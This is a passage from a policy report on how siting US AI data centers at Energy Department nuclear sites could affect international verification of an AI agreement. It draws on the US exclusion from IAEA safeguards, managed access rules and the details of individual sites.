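History gives this argument some support. On what Harack and colleagues call a pessimistic reading, states have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. Exempting militaries would also make negotiators' work easier. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out that the rules states can agree on will largely depend on what they can verify, and that the need for verification that can withstand determined cheating is greatest if militaries are not exempt. Negotiators who were short of time or technology might well exempt them.

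Siting could still matter, because an exemption needs a boundary. A government that exempted an activity would have to say which chips were doing it, and its rival would want some way to check. At a weapons site, the government could use the fence as the boundary, and any commercial chips inside would become exempt along with the rest. Siting could therefore make an existing exemption much larger. Harack and colleagues imagine a perfect verification system that covers 80 percent of a country's hardware, and say that whether the other 20 percent is tolerable depends on what the agreement is for. The unverified share would be harder to tolerate if it included the largest commercial data centers.

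Harack and colleagues' findings give the strongest support to the idea that location is minor, but even they warn that putting AI data centers near weapons sites could make an otherwise workable verification plan infeasible, or force a government to move its hardware in a hurry. Siting may well be a smaller obstacle than distrust between Washington and Beijing, but a government can easily avoid it before construction begins, which is not true of distrust. Even a small obstacle could prevent an agreement that had only just become possible.

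### Where the three answers part

Whether restricted siting would block inspection, complicate it or hardly affect it depends on five questions:

- How far would a national security exclusion reach, and would it cover places or only activities?
- How far are the data centers from classified areas, and would inspectors have to pass secret buildings to reach them?
- What must inspectors see? Tailored access is more plausible if instruments can do most of the work, and less so if foreign staff must regularly reach the racks.
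- What happened when inspectors went to secret sites in the past? Iraq's palaces support the case for obstruction, while inspections of American and Soviet missiles support the case for tailored access.
- What can governments arrange in advance? Leases and building plans might secure access before anyone needs it, but people who think location is minor would expect such preparations to achieve little without political will.

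## What the US exclusion from IAEA safeguards covers

The reach of a national security exclusion depends on its wording. The United States already has such an exclusion in its voluntary offer, under which it opens civil nuclear facilities to IAEA inspectors and keeps others closed. Federal agencies have applied that exclusion for more than 40 years, and American negotiators who needed a similar clause for AI would probably start from it.

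### Why a nuclear power invited inspectors

The offer grew out of a commercial dispute. In 1967 governments were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would require only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work. Japan and the European Community's non-nuclear members objected because they feared that inspections would disrupt their plants and expose their trade secrets, while American competitors faced neither problem. By the end of the year the dispute had become a serious obstacle to the treaty, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a State Department history of the offer that includes its text.

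President Lyndon Johnson responded on December 2, 1967, by offering to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain announced a similar offer two days later, and the two offers helped persuade the main industrial countries to accept the treaty.

The agreement, signed in 1977, was designed to share a burden. The United States was already known to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors did not need to establish that, and the agreement does not limit what the country does with its nuclear material. The IAEA checks only that material under safeguards remains under them unless the agreement allows its removal. Under Article 12, in the treaty text posted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the United States may move such material to a facility closed to inspectors if it notifies the agency first.

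### Who picks the facilities

Article 1(a) lets the IAEA apply safeguards to nuclear material in every American facility except those "associated with activities with direct national security significance". Johnson had spoken of excluding activities, but the agreement excludes the facilities associated with them, so secret work in one part of a building could exclude the whole building. Article 1 does not define how close the association must be.

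Under Article 1(b), the United States gives the IAEA a list of the facilities that pass this test, known as the Eligible Facilities List. The United States may add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate", and Article 34 allows it to do so at any time. If the IAEA has already selected a facility, the United States should announce the removal in advance unless the circumstances are exceptional. Disputes over what the agreement means can go to a three-member tribunal, but the phrase "as it deems appropriate" would leave the IAEA little basis for a challenge.

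The US government decides which facilities to list as eligible for inspection, and the IAEA chooses which of those to inspect, taking care not to treat similar American companies differently.

The United States added a centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, to the list in July 1983. The IAEA selected it the following month, and inspectors then made some unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls. The Energy Department canceled the project in June 1985 and, within two years of the plant's listing, took it off the list once the nuclear material had gone. The reason for that removal was innocent, but the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation explains the right of removal as a way to withdraw a facility that takes on national security work. A data center could take on such work by signing a contract with one customer.

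Cost has kept the IAEA from inspecting much of what is eligible. In the early 1970s, governments advising the agency realized that the United States and Britain would have as many eligible facilities as all the countries without nuclear weapons combined. Inspecting all the American and British ones would have doubled the agency's safeguards budget. Australia proposed that full inspections in the two countries concentrate on plants that were commercially sensitive or had advanced designs, and the IAEA agreed.

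The first list, in December 1980, had more than 200 facilities. According to *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a page by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian plants, more than 250 NRC-licensed facilities had been on the list at some point since 1980, and the IAEA had inspected twelve. The page was last reviewed in December 2020. Another NRC page, reviewed the same day, lists thirteen facilities inspected between 1980 and 2005: six power reactors, five fuel plants and two projects to dilute highly enriched uranium. At the time of the review, four licensed facilities were sending the IAEA accounts of their nuclear material under the *Protocol to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the IAEA. The protocol dates from the same time as the offer and sets lighter requirements, without routine inspections.

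Including the Energy Department's facilities raises the totals slightly. In *Implementation of IAEA Safeguards within the United States* (2021), a presentation for the NRC, Hanks counted about 300 facilities on the whole list, of which the IAEA had selected 21 since 1981. Only one, a plutonium store at the Savannah River Site, was under routine inspection in September 2021. The NRC publishes its part of the list, but the Energy Department's part is not public, so outsiders cannot see which of the department's facilities the government considers to be without national security significance.

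### What the Additional Protocol adds

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how much of Iraq's nuclear weapons program ordinary safeguards had failed to detect. IAEA members responded with a model agreement that gave the agency more information and access. The United States signed its own version in 1998. According to the NRC's *Additional Protocol*, the US version is nearly identical to the model for countries without nuclear weapons, apart from an article on national security.

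The voluntary offer deals with nuclear material in listed facilities, while the Additional Protocol extends to the industry around that material. The United States must declare uranium mines, factories that make nuclear equipment, certain exports, and research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material. These duties apply across the country, whether or not the IAEA has selected a facility. The agency can also ask for "complementary access", a visit to look for undeclared nuclear work or to settle a question about a declaration. It normally gives 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already on site. Hanks counted only two such visits in the United States, both in 2010, to a fuel plant in Virginia and a metals company in Pennsylvania.

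The Protocol has its own exclusion, worded more broadly than the original. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarizes it as covering any case where inspectors would gain access to activities of direct national security significance "or to locations or information associated with such activities". The United States can therefore keep inspectors out of a place because it is connected with such an activity, or because they would gain access to related information there.

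An exclusion also removes both steps of verification, declaration and inspection. In the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation*, Congress found that the United States would make no declarations about excluded locations and allow no inspections of them. An excluded building would therefore not appear on the inspectors' list.

### Managing access instead of refusing it

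The alternative to excluding inspectors is managed access, in which the host lets them in but controls what they see. Commerce Department regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile use the term for procedures that the American host team follows during a visit to protect sensitive technology, business secrets or national security activities. The United States and the IAEA agreed on some of these procedures in a subsidiary arrangement to the Protocol. Hosts may clear papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, limit sampling to the purpose of the visit and, in exceptional cases, admit only certain inspectors to part of a location.

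The list suits a uranium plart better than a data center. Inspectors looking for uranium can do their work with the computers covered, but covering them may prevent an inspection of the computers themselves. An AI agreement could keep the principle of managed access, but it would need new procedures.

Managed access and the national security exclusion are meant for the same kinds of secret, so the choice between them is a matter of judgment. In its instruction *Application of the National Security Exclusion*, the Department of Defense (DoD, 2019) tells its branches to use managed access as far as possible and to exclude inspectors where managed access would not protect the secret.

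The Code of Federal Regulations' *Access by representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency* requires companies that hold classified National Security Information under NRC rules to show it to IAEA representatives if it is relevant to an inspection and the NRC has authorized the disclosure in writing. Restricted Data, which includes weapons design, has stricter protection, and the law that carries out the Additional Protocol does not authorize disclosing any classified information. Still, the NRC rule would be a precedent for a government that wanted to show classified information to an inspector.

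### Who decides, and what happens in doubt

The IAEA has no say in what the United States excludes. DoD describes exclusion as a unilateral right of any lead agency with national security interests at stake. The lead agencies are the CIA, the NRC, and the departments of Energy, Defense, Commerce and State. A working group drawn from most of them vets the Eligible Facilities List each year, under committees that report up to the National Security Council.

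The Defense Department's procedures favor exclusion when officials are unsure. The department's branches have 60 days to review a proposed list or declaration. If they lack the information to judge a facility, they must exclude it until the information arrives. If officials disagree during a visit and the treaty leaves no time to resolve the disagreement, the department's members of the host team must apply the exclusion in the meantime.

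The Defense Department also defines national security broadly. Its definition covers any current or former department activity connected with military, national security or homeland defense capability, including research, supply and infrastructure support, even if the associated information is unclassified. On this reading, the word "direct" in the treaty does little to narrow the exclusion. Under the instruction, the department will also exclude a facility belonging to somebody else if it is so close to a defense site that a visit could give inspectors access to that site.

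These rules bind the Defense Department but not the Energy Department, which would be the landlord of the planned data centers. The Energy Department has its own manual, *Manual for Implementation of the Voluntary Offer Safeguards Agreement and Additional Protocol* (Veal, 2008). But the Defense Department also reviews the Energy Department's proposed lists, so the Defense Department's concern about neighbors could affect land it does not own.

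### What Congress required

The Additional Protocol took effect in 2009, eleven years after the United States signed it. The Senate gave its consent in 2004, Congress passed the implementing law in 2006, and President George W. Bush assigned the work to agencies by executive order in 2008. If an AI agreement needed the same steps, inspections could take a long time to begin, even if both governments were keen.

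The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* bans inspections of "current or former" sites of direct national security significance, but does not make clear whether a former site must still be significant today. A closed plant could be excluded because of what it once made, or only if a visit could reveal something that matters now. The Defense Department's contracting rules, the DFARS's *National security exclusion*, call for a review of both current and former activities, which leaves room for officials to conclude that an old activity no longer matters.

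Former sites are a valid nuclear concern because dust and soil at an old plant can reveal what workers did there decades ago. Congress was especially wary of environmental sampling, which IAEA inspectors use to find such traces. Before allowing it anywhere in the United States, the president must report to Congress that the sampling is necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect secret nuclear work in a country without nuclear weapons, and that it will reveal nothing of direct national security significance. Setting a good example for other countries does not count as necessary. An inspector counting chips in a new building would not need to take samples, so the case for excluding former sites is much weaker for AI than for uranium.

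Complementary access requires the U.S. government's authorization under *22 USC 8121*. Another section of the U.S. Code requires American officials to accompany inspectors at all times, and the president to have officials assess at least every five years whether the country's secrets remain safe from inspectors. Citizens of countries that the State Department designates as supporters of terrorism cannot come as inspectors.

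Officials must also normally ask for the consent of a private owner, who can refuse for any reason or none. The government can then ask a federal judge for a warrant, which the judge must grant promptly if the government shows that it chose the location based on specific evidence or a neutral plan and that the visit fits the Protocol. Under the U.S. Code, an owner who obstructs an authorized visit faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each day of obstruction. That is a large sum for a small metals company, but the owner of a data center that costs billions of dollars could pay it indefinitely.

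The same law bars inspectors from seeing financial, personnel and research data unless the Protocol requires otherwise. Inspectors can still weigh a fuel plant's uranium if the plant withholds its research files. At an AI data center, however, research data could include records of what the chips were used to train, so copying the exemption into rules for AI inspections might deny inspectors the evidence they most need.

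### How China and Russia made their offers

China and Russia also have voluntary agreements with the IAEA, but these cover only nuclear material in peaceful facilities that each government designates, whereas the US agreement covers everything the government does not exclude. The difference is smaller in practice because the United States also writes its own list of facilities. Russia inherited the Soviet Union's 1985 agreement, and China's dates from 1988. Both countries also have additional protocols, China's in force since 2002 and Russia's since 2007. These are narrower than the US protocol and deal mainly with nuclear trade and cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons. If China proposed the same approach in talks on AI, it might offer to open whichever data centers it chose to name, and it would not have to claim a national security exclusion for the rest.

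### Why the agreements do not reach AI chips

All these texts concern nuclear material and related activities. The Eligible Facilities List covers only places that contain such material, so the government could not add an ordinary data center to it. The exclusions only remove nuclear duties that would otherwise apply. Under these agreements, AI chips at a weapons site are neither open to IAEA inspection nor exempt from it, because no duty to declare or show them exists yet.

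IAEA safeguards could still involve a data center if it had its own reactor. The reactor could go on the list, and if the IAEA then selected it, the United States would have to describe the buildings on the reactor's site, as a Commerce Department notice reposted by Visual Compliance indicates. A data center inside the site boundary would have to be included. An inspector might ask to look inside it for undeclared nuclear material, but would have no right to count the chips or ask what they were computing.

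The agreements also offer a model for a future clause on AI, and they are evidence of what the United States tends to ask for.

As a model for an AI agreement, these terms have the advantage of being familiar. The Senate approved the voluntary offer unanimously in 1980, and the agencies know how to apply it. But the terms were written for inspections that nobody relied on to restrain the United States, so an exclusion that the host alone controls does little damage. Under an AI agreement between rivals, each side would depend on inspections to learn whether the other was keeping its promises, and the same exclusion could ruin the agreement. Copying Article 12 would be worse still, since it would let a government move chips from an inspected hall to a secret one by sending a notice.

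Past practice is mixed evidence of how broadly the United States would apply an exclusion to future inspections. The wording of the nuclear exclusion has expanded over time. In 1967 Johnson excluded certain activities. The 1977 agreement excluded facilities associated with them, the 1998 Protocol added locations and information, and Congress added former sites in 2006. Each step gave security officials more grounds to refuse access. But the United States volunteered for these agreements and expected to learn nothing about a rival from them. Under the INF Treaty, it opened its own missile bases because it wanted to see Soviet ones. It has also sometimes applied the nuclear exclusion less widely than the wording allows, as when it let IAEA inspectors into storage vaults at Oak Ridge and Savannah River.

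### One clause and three data centers

If negotiators adapted Article 1(a) for AI, inspectors could check all AI chips in every American data center except those associated with activities of direct national security significance. Small changes to this wording would greatly change what inspectors could check. The exclusion could apply to sites, exempting everything on certain land. It could apply to facilities, as in Article 1(a). Or it could apply to activities, exempting only the chips doing secret work and letting inspectors check the others in the same data hall.

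Three cases help clarify what the exclusion covers. The first is a commercial data center with 100,000 chips on leased land at a closed enrichment plant. The second is the same data center after a classified customer has rented 2,000 of the chips. The third is a supercomputer that a weapons laboratory owns and uses to simulate warheads.

| | Exclusion by site | Exclusion by facility | Exclusion by activity |
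|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial data center at a closed enrichment plant | Exempt if past defense work counts | Open | Open |
| Same building with one classified customer | Probably exempt | All 100,000 chips exempt | 2,000 chips exempt, 98,000 open |
| Weapons laboratory's supercomputer | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt while it does weapons work |

Whether the exclusion covers a commercial data center depends almost entirely on whether the site's defense work has ended. The Energy Department's *Beneficial Reuse* describes the four places the department chose for AI data centers as sites that "served the national defense". A lawyer opposing inspection could quote that description, but under a clause based on facilities, the lawyer would have to show that the data center itself was associated with secret work. A lease from the Energy Department would be weak evidence of that. The argument would be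 stronger if secret work continued next door and the government adopted the Defense Department's rule about neighbors.

US law already draws some of these lines around facilities. The statute that defines the weapons laboratories and plants, *50 USC 2471*, lists the Y-12 Plant at Oak Ridge and the tritium facilities at Savannah River, but not the whole of either reservation. It does not list Paducah, although the energy secretary can add facilities in consultation with Congress. A negotiator who wanted a narrow exclusion could cite this list to show that the government can distinguish a weapons plant from the land around it.

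The classified customer makes the biggest difference. If the clause exempts whole facilities, a contract for 2 percent of a building's chips could exempt all of them, 50 times as much computing as the secret work uses. A government could do this by accident, or deliberately, by placing small contracts wherever it wanted to keep inspectors out. Under a definition as broad as the Defense Department's, the customer's work might not have to be classified.

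Nuclear contractors already face a similar process. Under the DFARS's *Requirement for Contractor to Notify DoD* (2009), a company that must declare activities under the Additional Protocol has to tell the Pentagon if it does defense work close enough for an inspection to reveal it. The Pentagon then assesses whether inspectors can come in safely or prepares the case for an exclusion. The company may not admit inspectors if the Pentagon applies an exclusion; otherwise, it must use managed access to protect the defense work. One defense contract can therefore close a commercial location to inspectors, but officials must first consider admitting them. According to the DFARS's *Contract clause*, the rule was in force in May 2026 and covers only programs involving nuclear or radiological material and related technology, so an ordinary contract for AI computing would not trigger it.

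A clause based on activities would keep 98,000 chips open to inspection, but it would be the hardest to check. The owner could say that the classified customer was using 2,000 chips when it was using 20,000, and chips could switch from one customer to another overnight. Inspectors would need a way to confirm which chips were doing classified work without seeing the work itself. A clause based on facilities would be easier to check because buildings have fixed boundaries.

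The wording matters least for the laboratory's supercomputer. All three versions exempt it when it simulates warheads, and the energy secretary would probably want the same control over AI inspectors at a weapons laboratory that the law already gives over IAEA inspectors. An activity clause might in theory allow inspections when the machine is used for unclassified science, but few governments would admit a rival's inspectors to a weapons laboratory to check a few open research projects. Other states would lose little by accepting this exemption if the machine were small compared with the commercial data centers.

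Whichever version the negotiators chose, they would also have to decide whether to copy Article 34 and let the United States take a data center off the list at any time. If they did, the commercial building would stay open to inspection only as long as the US government wanted. China would presumably ask for the same right.

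## How close the data centers stand to classified areas

If the Energy Department adopted the Defense Department's rule about buildings near defense sites for AI inspections, whether inspectors could enter a commercial data center would depend partly on its distance from the nearest classified area. Public documents establish that distance fairly well for Oak Ridge, where the Energy Department has put its plans on hold, but less well for the sites where developers still expect to build.

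### How the Energy Department grades its land

A fence around a nuclear site does not mean that everything inside is classified. The Energy Department's rules on physical protection divide its land into grades, each with its own conditions of entry:

- General access areas are open to the public with few restrictions.
- Property protection areas contain government property that guards protect from theft and damage. Visitors usually need a badge but not a security clearance.
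- Limited areas contain classified information or equipment, or modest quantities of nuclear material. Anyone without the right clearance needs an escort.
- Protected areas contain larger quantities of material that could be used in weapons, behind alarms and searches at the entrance.
- Material access areas, which lie inside protected areas, contain the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that a thief would most want.

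The limited area is the lowest grade of security area that counts as classified, and a single reservation can contain every grade. An inspector visiting a data center in a property protection area might need only a badge and an escort. If the only road to the data center ran through a limited area, the visit would be much harder to arrange.

Foreign citizens face further checks. The department's order on visits by foreign nationals requires a site to review and approve them before they enter any non-public area, even for unclassified work. Citizens of countries on the department's sensitive list also need background checks, and citizens of countries that the State Department designates as sponsors of terrorism need approval from senior officials in Washington. Congress's ban on Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean citizens at weapons sites applies in addition to this order.

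The US Department of Energy has limited tours to US citizens even on vacant land. It applied this rule when it showed developers around its Paducah site in Kentucky in December 2025, according to a summary of the department's *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer*. Three months later, the National Nuclear Security Administration set the same condition for a tour of the plutonium weapons plant it is building at Savannah River. A treaty could override such a rule for inspectors.

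### What counts as Restricted Data

Many of the secrets at these sites are Restricted Data, a legal category that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy. Restricted Data is classified from its creation, whoever creates it, while most other government secrets become classified when an official decides they should be. It stays classified until the government removes it from the category.

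The definition of Restricted Data covers information, not land, so an ordinary AI model would not become Restricted Data by running on chips at Savannah River. A calculation that revealed how to design a warhead could be Restricted Data wherever it was run.

Enrichment plants can contain classified equipment long after they close. Paducah and Portsmouth enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers. The industry now considers the process obsolete, but the details of the barriers remain secret because another country could still learn from them.

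### Paducah

The Paducah project is the largest for which the U.S. Department of Energy has published a full list of partners. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the investment firm Brookfield would develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt data center campus, and the energy company NextEra would build and own the power supply. It would include 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. Private investors would pay the more than $100 billion cost. The department expects construction to finish in 2031, while the partners gave 2032 (Site Selection, 2026). The partners also said that more than 1.2 of the 1.8 gigawatts would be available for computing.

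As of July 2026, the partners had not named any customers. The Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the customers only as "America's most advanced artificial intelligence companies", which suggests commercial work. But the summary of the department's request for offers mentions "national defense initiatives" among the reasons for redeveloping the site. The phrase might refer to military customers, or it might be language the administration uses about AI in general.

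The location is only partly settled. The site covers 3,556 acres, and officials told developers that they would start with 785 acres in its western part. A presentation that December, *Updates on AI/Data Centers and Advanced Reactors* (Akers, 2025), put the available land at up to 700 acres, to be developed in three phases. The project's description places the data center on the former plant site and the power plant somewhere nearby. None of these documents gives the distance to the buildings where classified equipment remains.

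Inspectors would probably have to work around the cleanup for decades. The department expects to finish it in 2065, 34 years after the data center's planned completion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The work includes taking apart the converters, the large vessels that held the diffusion barriers. Workers could cover such parts or move them out of sight before a visit, and fewer secrets would remain nearby as they demolished each building.

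Paducah could also gain new secrets. In August 2025 the department leased 100 acres there to General Matter, which plans to enrich uranium on the site. A modern enrichment plant would probably worry security officials more than the remains of an obsolete one. Paducah may therefore be least secret in the years between the old plant and the new one, when Brookfield plans to build.

### Portsmouth

Portsmouth, near Piketon in southern Ohio, was not among the four sites the department chose in 2025, but it is now one of the department's two priorities for data center leases. The Japanese investment company SoftBank announced the project there on March 20, 2026. Its affiliate SB Energy is working with the utility AEP Ohio on power generation and transmission, and a US-Japan trade agreement would supply $33.3 billion for the gas-fired generation, as Newsday (2026) reported. It is less clear which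 companies would use the chips.

The old diffusion plant at Portsmouth is being cleaned up, like the one at Paducah, but Centrus Energy also enriches uranium at the site in centrifuges whose design is classified. Inspectors visiting the data center would have no reason to enter the centrifuge plant, though they might have to come near it. Published accounts of the project do not give the distance between the two, but a chip inspector would not need to go nearly as close as the IAEA inspectors who entered centrifuge halls there in the 1980s.

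### Savannah River

At Savannah River, the landlord would be NNSA, the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons program. In July 2026 it chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease for a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, first from gas and later from nuclear reactors (NNSA 2026). Amentum had not won a final lease, and the project still had to pass safety and security evaluations. Amentum's partners include the data center company DC BLOX, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

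NNSA's *Request for Proposals* (2025) would have the tenant finance, build, own and operate the data center. According to a summary of the supporting files, the agency expected mainly commercial AI work and would consider leases of up to 50 years.

The files give coordinates for ten tracts totaling 3,103 acres, of which the agency expected to lease about 450. It was also willing to discuss other locations. The announcement of Amentum's selection does not identify a tract, so outsiders cannot yet measure the distance to the tritium plant or the new plutonium plant. A 450-acre site would take up about 0.2 percent of the 310-square-mile reservation and could lie miles from any weapons work or share a road with it.

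According to the summary, people could work at the tenant's data center without a security clearance but would need badges to enter the Savannah River Site. The lack of a clearance requirement suggests that the agency does not plan to make the data center a classified area. Because of the badge requirement, an inspector would meet federal guards before reaching a private building.

A Chinese inspector would have the most trouble getting access. At Paducah the department's cleanup office is the landlord, so a commercial data center should easily fall outside the congressional ban on visitors to weapons sites. At Savannah River the tenant would have to persuade the weapons agency that the ban did not apply, and the inspector might still need to cross that agency's land.

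### Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge currently has no data center project. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (August 2026) that the department had received proposals for two parcels but was turning them down for now while it tried to complete leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. A department spokesman said the department had not ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

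The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) is the most detailed public evidence of where the department was willing to put private AI compute. One parcel covers about 95 acres at a highway junction just west of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, outside the laboratory's fence. A state highway divides the parcel. The department told bidders that the site had "no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions", although nearby patrol roads and some land to the west are off limits.

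The other parcel, of up to 150 acres, is even more open. Private and other non-federal land surrounds it. The parcel includes the footprint of K-25, the uranium enrichment plant that the government built for the Manhattan Project and finished demolishing in 2013. The footprint is now part of a national historical park, and tourists visit the museum beside it every day. The department expected any new building on the footprint to convey the scale of the old one to visitors on a viewing platform.

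Y-12, the plant that makes uranium parts for warheads, is on the same Oak Ridge reservation but several miles from both parcels. A foreign inspector could have reached either parcel by public road. Inspectors would therefore have faced few physical obstacles, and exempting the whole reservation from inspection would have protected very little at the data center itself.

### Idaho

The department invited applications for Idaho National Laboratory in September 2025 and planned to choose developers by December 19, but it does not appear to have announced a choice. It had identified nearly 44,000 acres for possible leasing, including land where NuScale once planned to build reactors, according to Exchange Monitor's *RadWaste & Materials Monitor Vol. 18 No. 34*. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* gives a figure of up to 100,000 acres.

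Either figure leaves room to build far from classified work. The most obvious place to avoid is the Naval Reactors Facility, where the Navy examines used fuel from its warships, because the congressional ban also covers sites that support naval nuclear propulsion. No developer or plot has been chosen, so nobody can say how close a data center would be to the facility.

### The five sites compared

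| Site | Project and latest known status | Distance from classified work | Likely obstacle to an inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah | 1.8 GW; Brookfield chosen in July 2026, completion expected in 2031 or 2032 | Not published; old enrichment equipment remains on the site | Cleanup work nearby, and possibly a new enrichment plant |
| Portsmouth | SoftBank project announced in March 2026; lease not yet signed in August | Not published; centrifuges operate on the site | Route past the centrifuge plant |
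| Savannah River | 1 GW; Amentum negotiating a lease as of July 2026 | Not published; ten possible tracts | Badges at the site entrance and the ban on some nationalities |
| Oak Ridge | Proposals turned down for now as of August 2026 | Outside the laboratory's fence, several miles from Y-12 | Few physical obstacles |
| Idaho | No developer announced | Unknown until the department chooses a plot | Depends on the plot |

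### What the department asks of its tenants

The solicitations cover foreign ownership in detail but barely address foreign visitors. At Oak Ridge, bidders had to be American companies under majority American ownership and control, and the department would screen every proposal for foreign influence. It would repeat the screening throughout the lease, and the tenant would have 15 business days to report any change in foreign ownership or control. Companies could not appeal the department's findings.

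At Paducah, the department would conduct a security review of any lease involving foreign owners, and a tenant would need the department's written consent before transferring rights to a company under foreign influence. SoftBank's role at Portsmouth shows that officials will accept a foreign partner from an allied country. These rules are meant to stop a rival from gaining control of a data center or learning its secrets over many years. An escorted inspector who visits for a few days poses a different kind of risk, which the rules do not address.

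The Oak Ridge terms would also have given the department considerable control over access and security at the tenant's site. It could enter at reasonable times, or at any time in an emergency, and could require a fence of a type it approved. The tenant would have had to submit a security plan, which officials could tighten later, and could not do anything that harmed the security of the wider site. The department could end the lease if it found a serious risk that the tenant could not reduce. A summary of the draft lease in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposals* lists a national emergency and a change in the laboratory's mission as further grounds for ending it.

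A plot that is open to the public today could therefore become guarded even if the tenant stays the same. An administration that disliked inspections could cite site security and ask for a new fence or stricter badge rules. But if the final leases follow the Oak Ridge terms, an administration willing to allow inspections could use the same powers to overrule a tenant that tried to keep inspectors out.

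### The weapons laboratories' own machines

The three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, have supercomputers much closer to secret work than any of the planned commercial data centers. Livermore's El Capitan simulates nuclear weapons on a classified network. Los Alamos has put OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, which also runs on a classified network. Scientists from all three laboratories use Venado. The government owns these machines, their users have clearances, and the rooms they are in are classified areas.

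Outside scientists use Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and most of its work is open research, so an inspector might be able to visit it under the ordinary rules for foreign visitors. El Capitan would be off limits under almost any agreement the US government would sign.

The classified machines are also small by commercial standards. El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts, so the Paducah campus would have 60 times as much power. Venado, at Los Alamos, is smaller still and runs models that OpenAI trained elsewhere. If an agreement limited the training of new models, its inspectors would have much more reason to visit Paducah than Los Alamos.

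The separation between commercial and classified machines may not last. In the winter of 2025–26, NNSA asked companies how they could help it develop classified AI for nuclear weapons work and what forms of partnership might work, according to the summary of its request for information. The agency did not propose using leased data centers for this. At Oak Ridge, however, the Department of Energy listed supporting the laboratory's own computing needs, from as early as October 2028, as one of its aims for the parcel beside the laboratory. It also invited bidders to discuss providing computing to government researchers, but it did not commit to buying any and required each project to be viable without the department as a customer.

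Most of that computing could be unclassified and would add no new secrets. For classified work, however, the operator would have to create a limited area around the racks used, with cleared staff and its own locked doors. The distance between the commercial chips and the nearest classified information would then shrink from miles to the width of a wall, at Paducah or at any other data center that accepted classified work.

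## What inspectors would need to see, and what an exempt hall could hold

A wall between commercial chips and classified racks would matter much more if inspectors had to open the racks than if they could work from outside the building. What they would have to do depends on what they must verify under an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the options in detail, based partly on 18 interviews with experts. It covers only large-scale AI, defined as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Catching smaller violations would take more precise and intrusive methods, perhaps extending even to consumer hardware.

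Their framework gives inspectors three main jobs:

- **Check declared uses.** Inspectors confirm that the operator produced its models and outputs as it declared, and that these follow the rules.
- **Account for known data centers.** Inspectors confirm that the declared work explains nearly everything the chips in these buildings did.
- **Look for hidden data centers.** Inspectors search for undeclared clusters, including large numbers of chips scattered over many places.

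A government that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever check inspectors did least well, so the weakest check roughly determines the chance of catching it. If a hall were exempt, inspectors could not fully account for known data centers, even if they searched perfectly for hidden ones.

Some agreements would require less than this. If a treaty only capped the number of chips a country could own, inspectors would have to find and count the chips but could ignore what they computed. If a treaty only required developers to run certain safety tests, inspectors would need proof that the tests took place but would not have to examine anything else in the hall.

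### Counting chips and checking the building

Scher and Thiergart explain that chip counts and cameras are mainly meant to ensure that declared chips do not leave a data center. Inspectors would therefore want cameras at doors and loading docks as well as in the halls. If the data center shared a dock with a weapons plant, those cameras could also record the plant's staff and deliveries. A separate entrance would avoid most of this problem.

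Inspectors who count the chips in one building cannot detect chips that never arrived there. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, checking where each one is and who owns it. Chips already in use would be harder to track, because inspectors would have to reconstruct their history.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the nuclear agency's tools with possible equivalents for AI. One possible declaration is a hardware inventory report, a confidential list of a data center's chips, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. It is modeled on the itemized list of nuclear material that a plant must give the IAEA. Krawec rates the report's feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand one. The sensitivity of its contents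 should be less of an obstacle. Baker and colleagues consider a list of chips much less sensitive than a record of what the chips do, and point out that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Inspectors could also check a building's design during construction. The IAEA does this at nuclear plants to check for hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues propose similar checks for hidden rooms full of chips. On a weapons site, the drawings might show buried cables, tunnels and alarms that also serve classified buildings. The host could remove these from the copies it gave inspectors, but the inspectors would be looking for tunnels and cables missing from the drawings.

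Inspectors can use satellites to look for data centers without entering the country. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, commercial satellites can identify cooling units and movements of computing equipment, and infrared images can show heat from chips. A government could still hide a data center by putting it underground or releasing its heat into a large body of water, so Baker and colleagues treat satellites as a supplement. Satellites would add little at a hall the government has already announced, but they would also reveal no new secrets nearby, because foreign satellites can already photograph weapons sites.

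### Establishing what the chips have done

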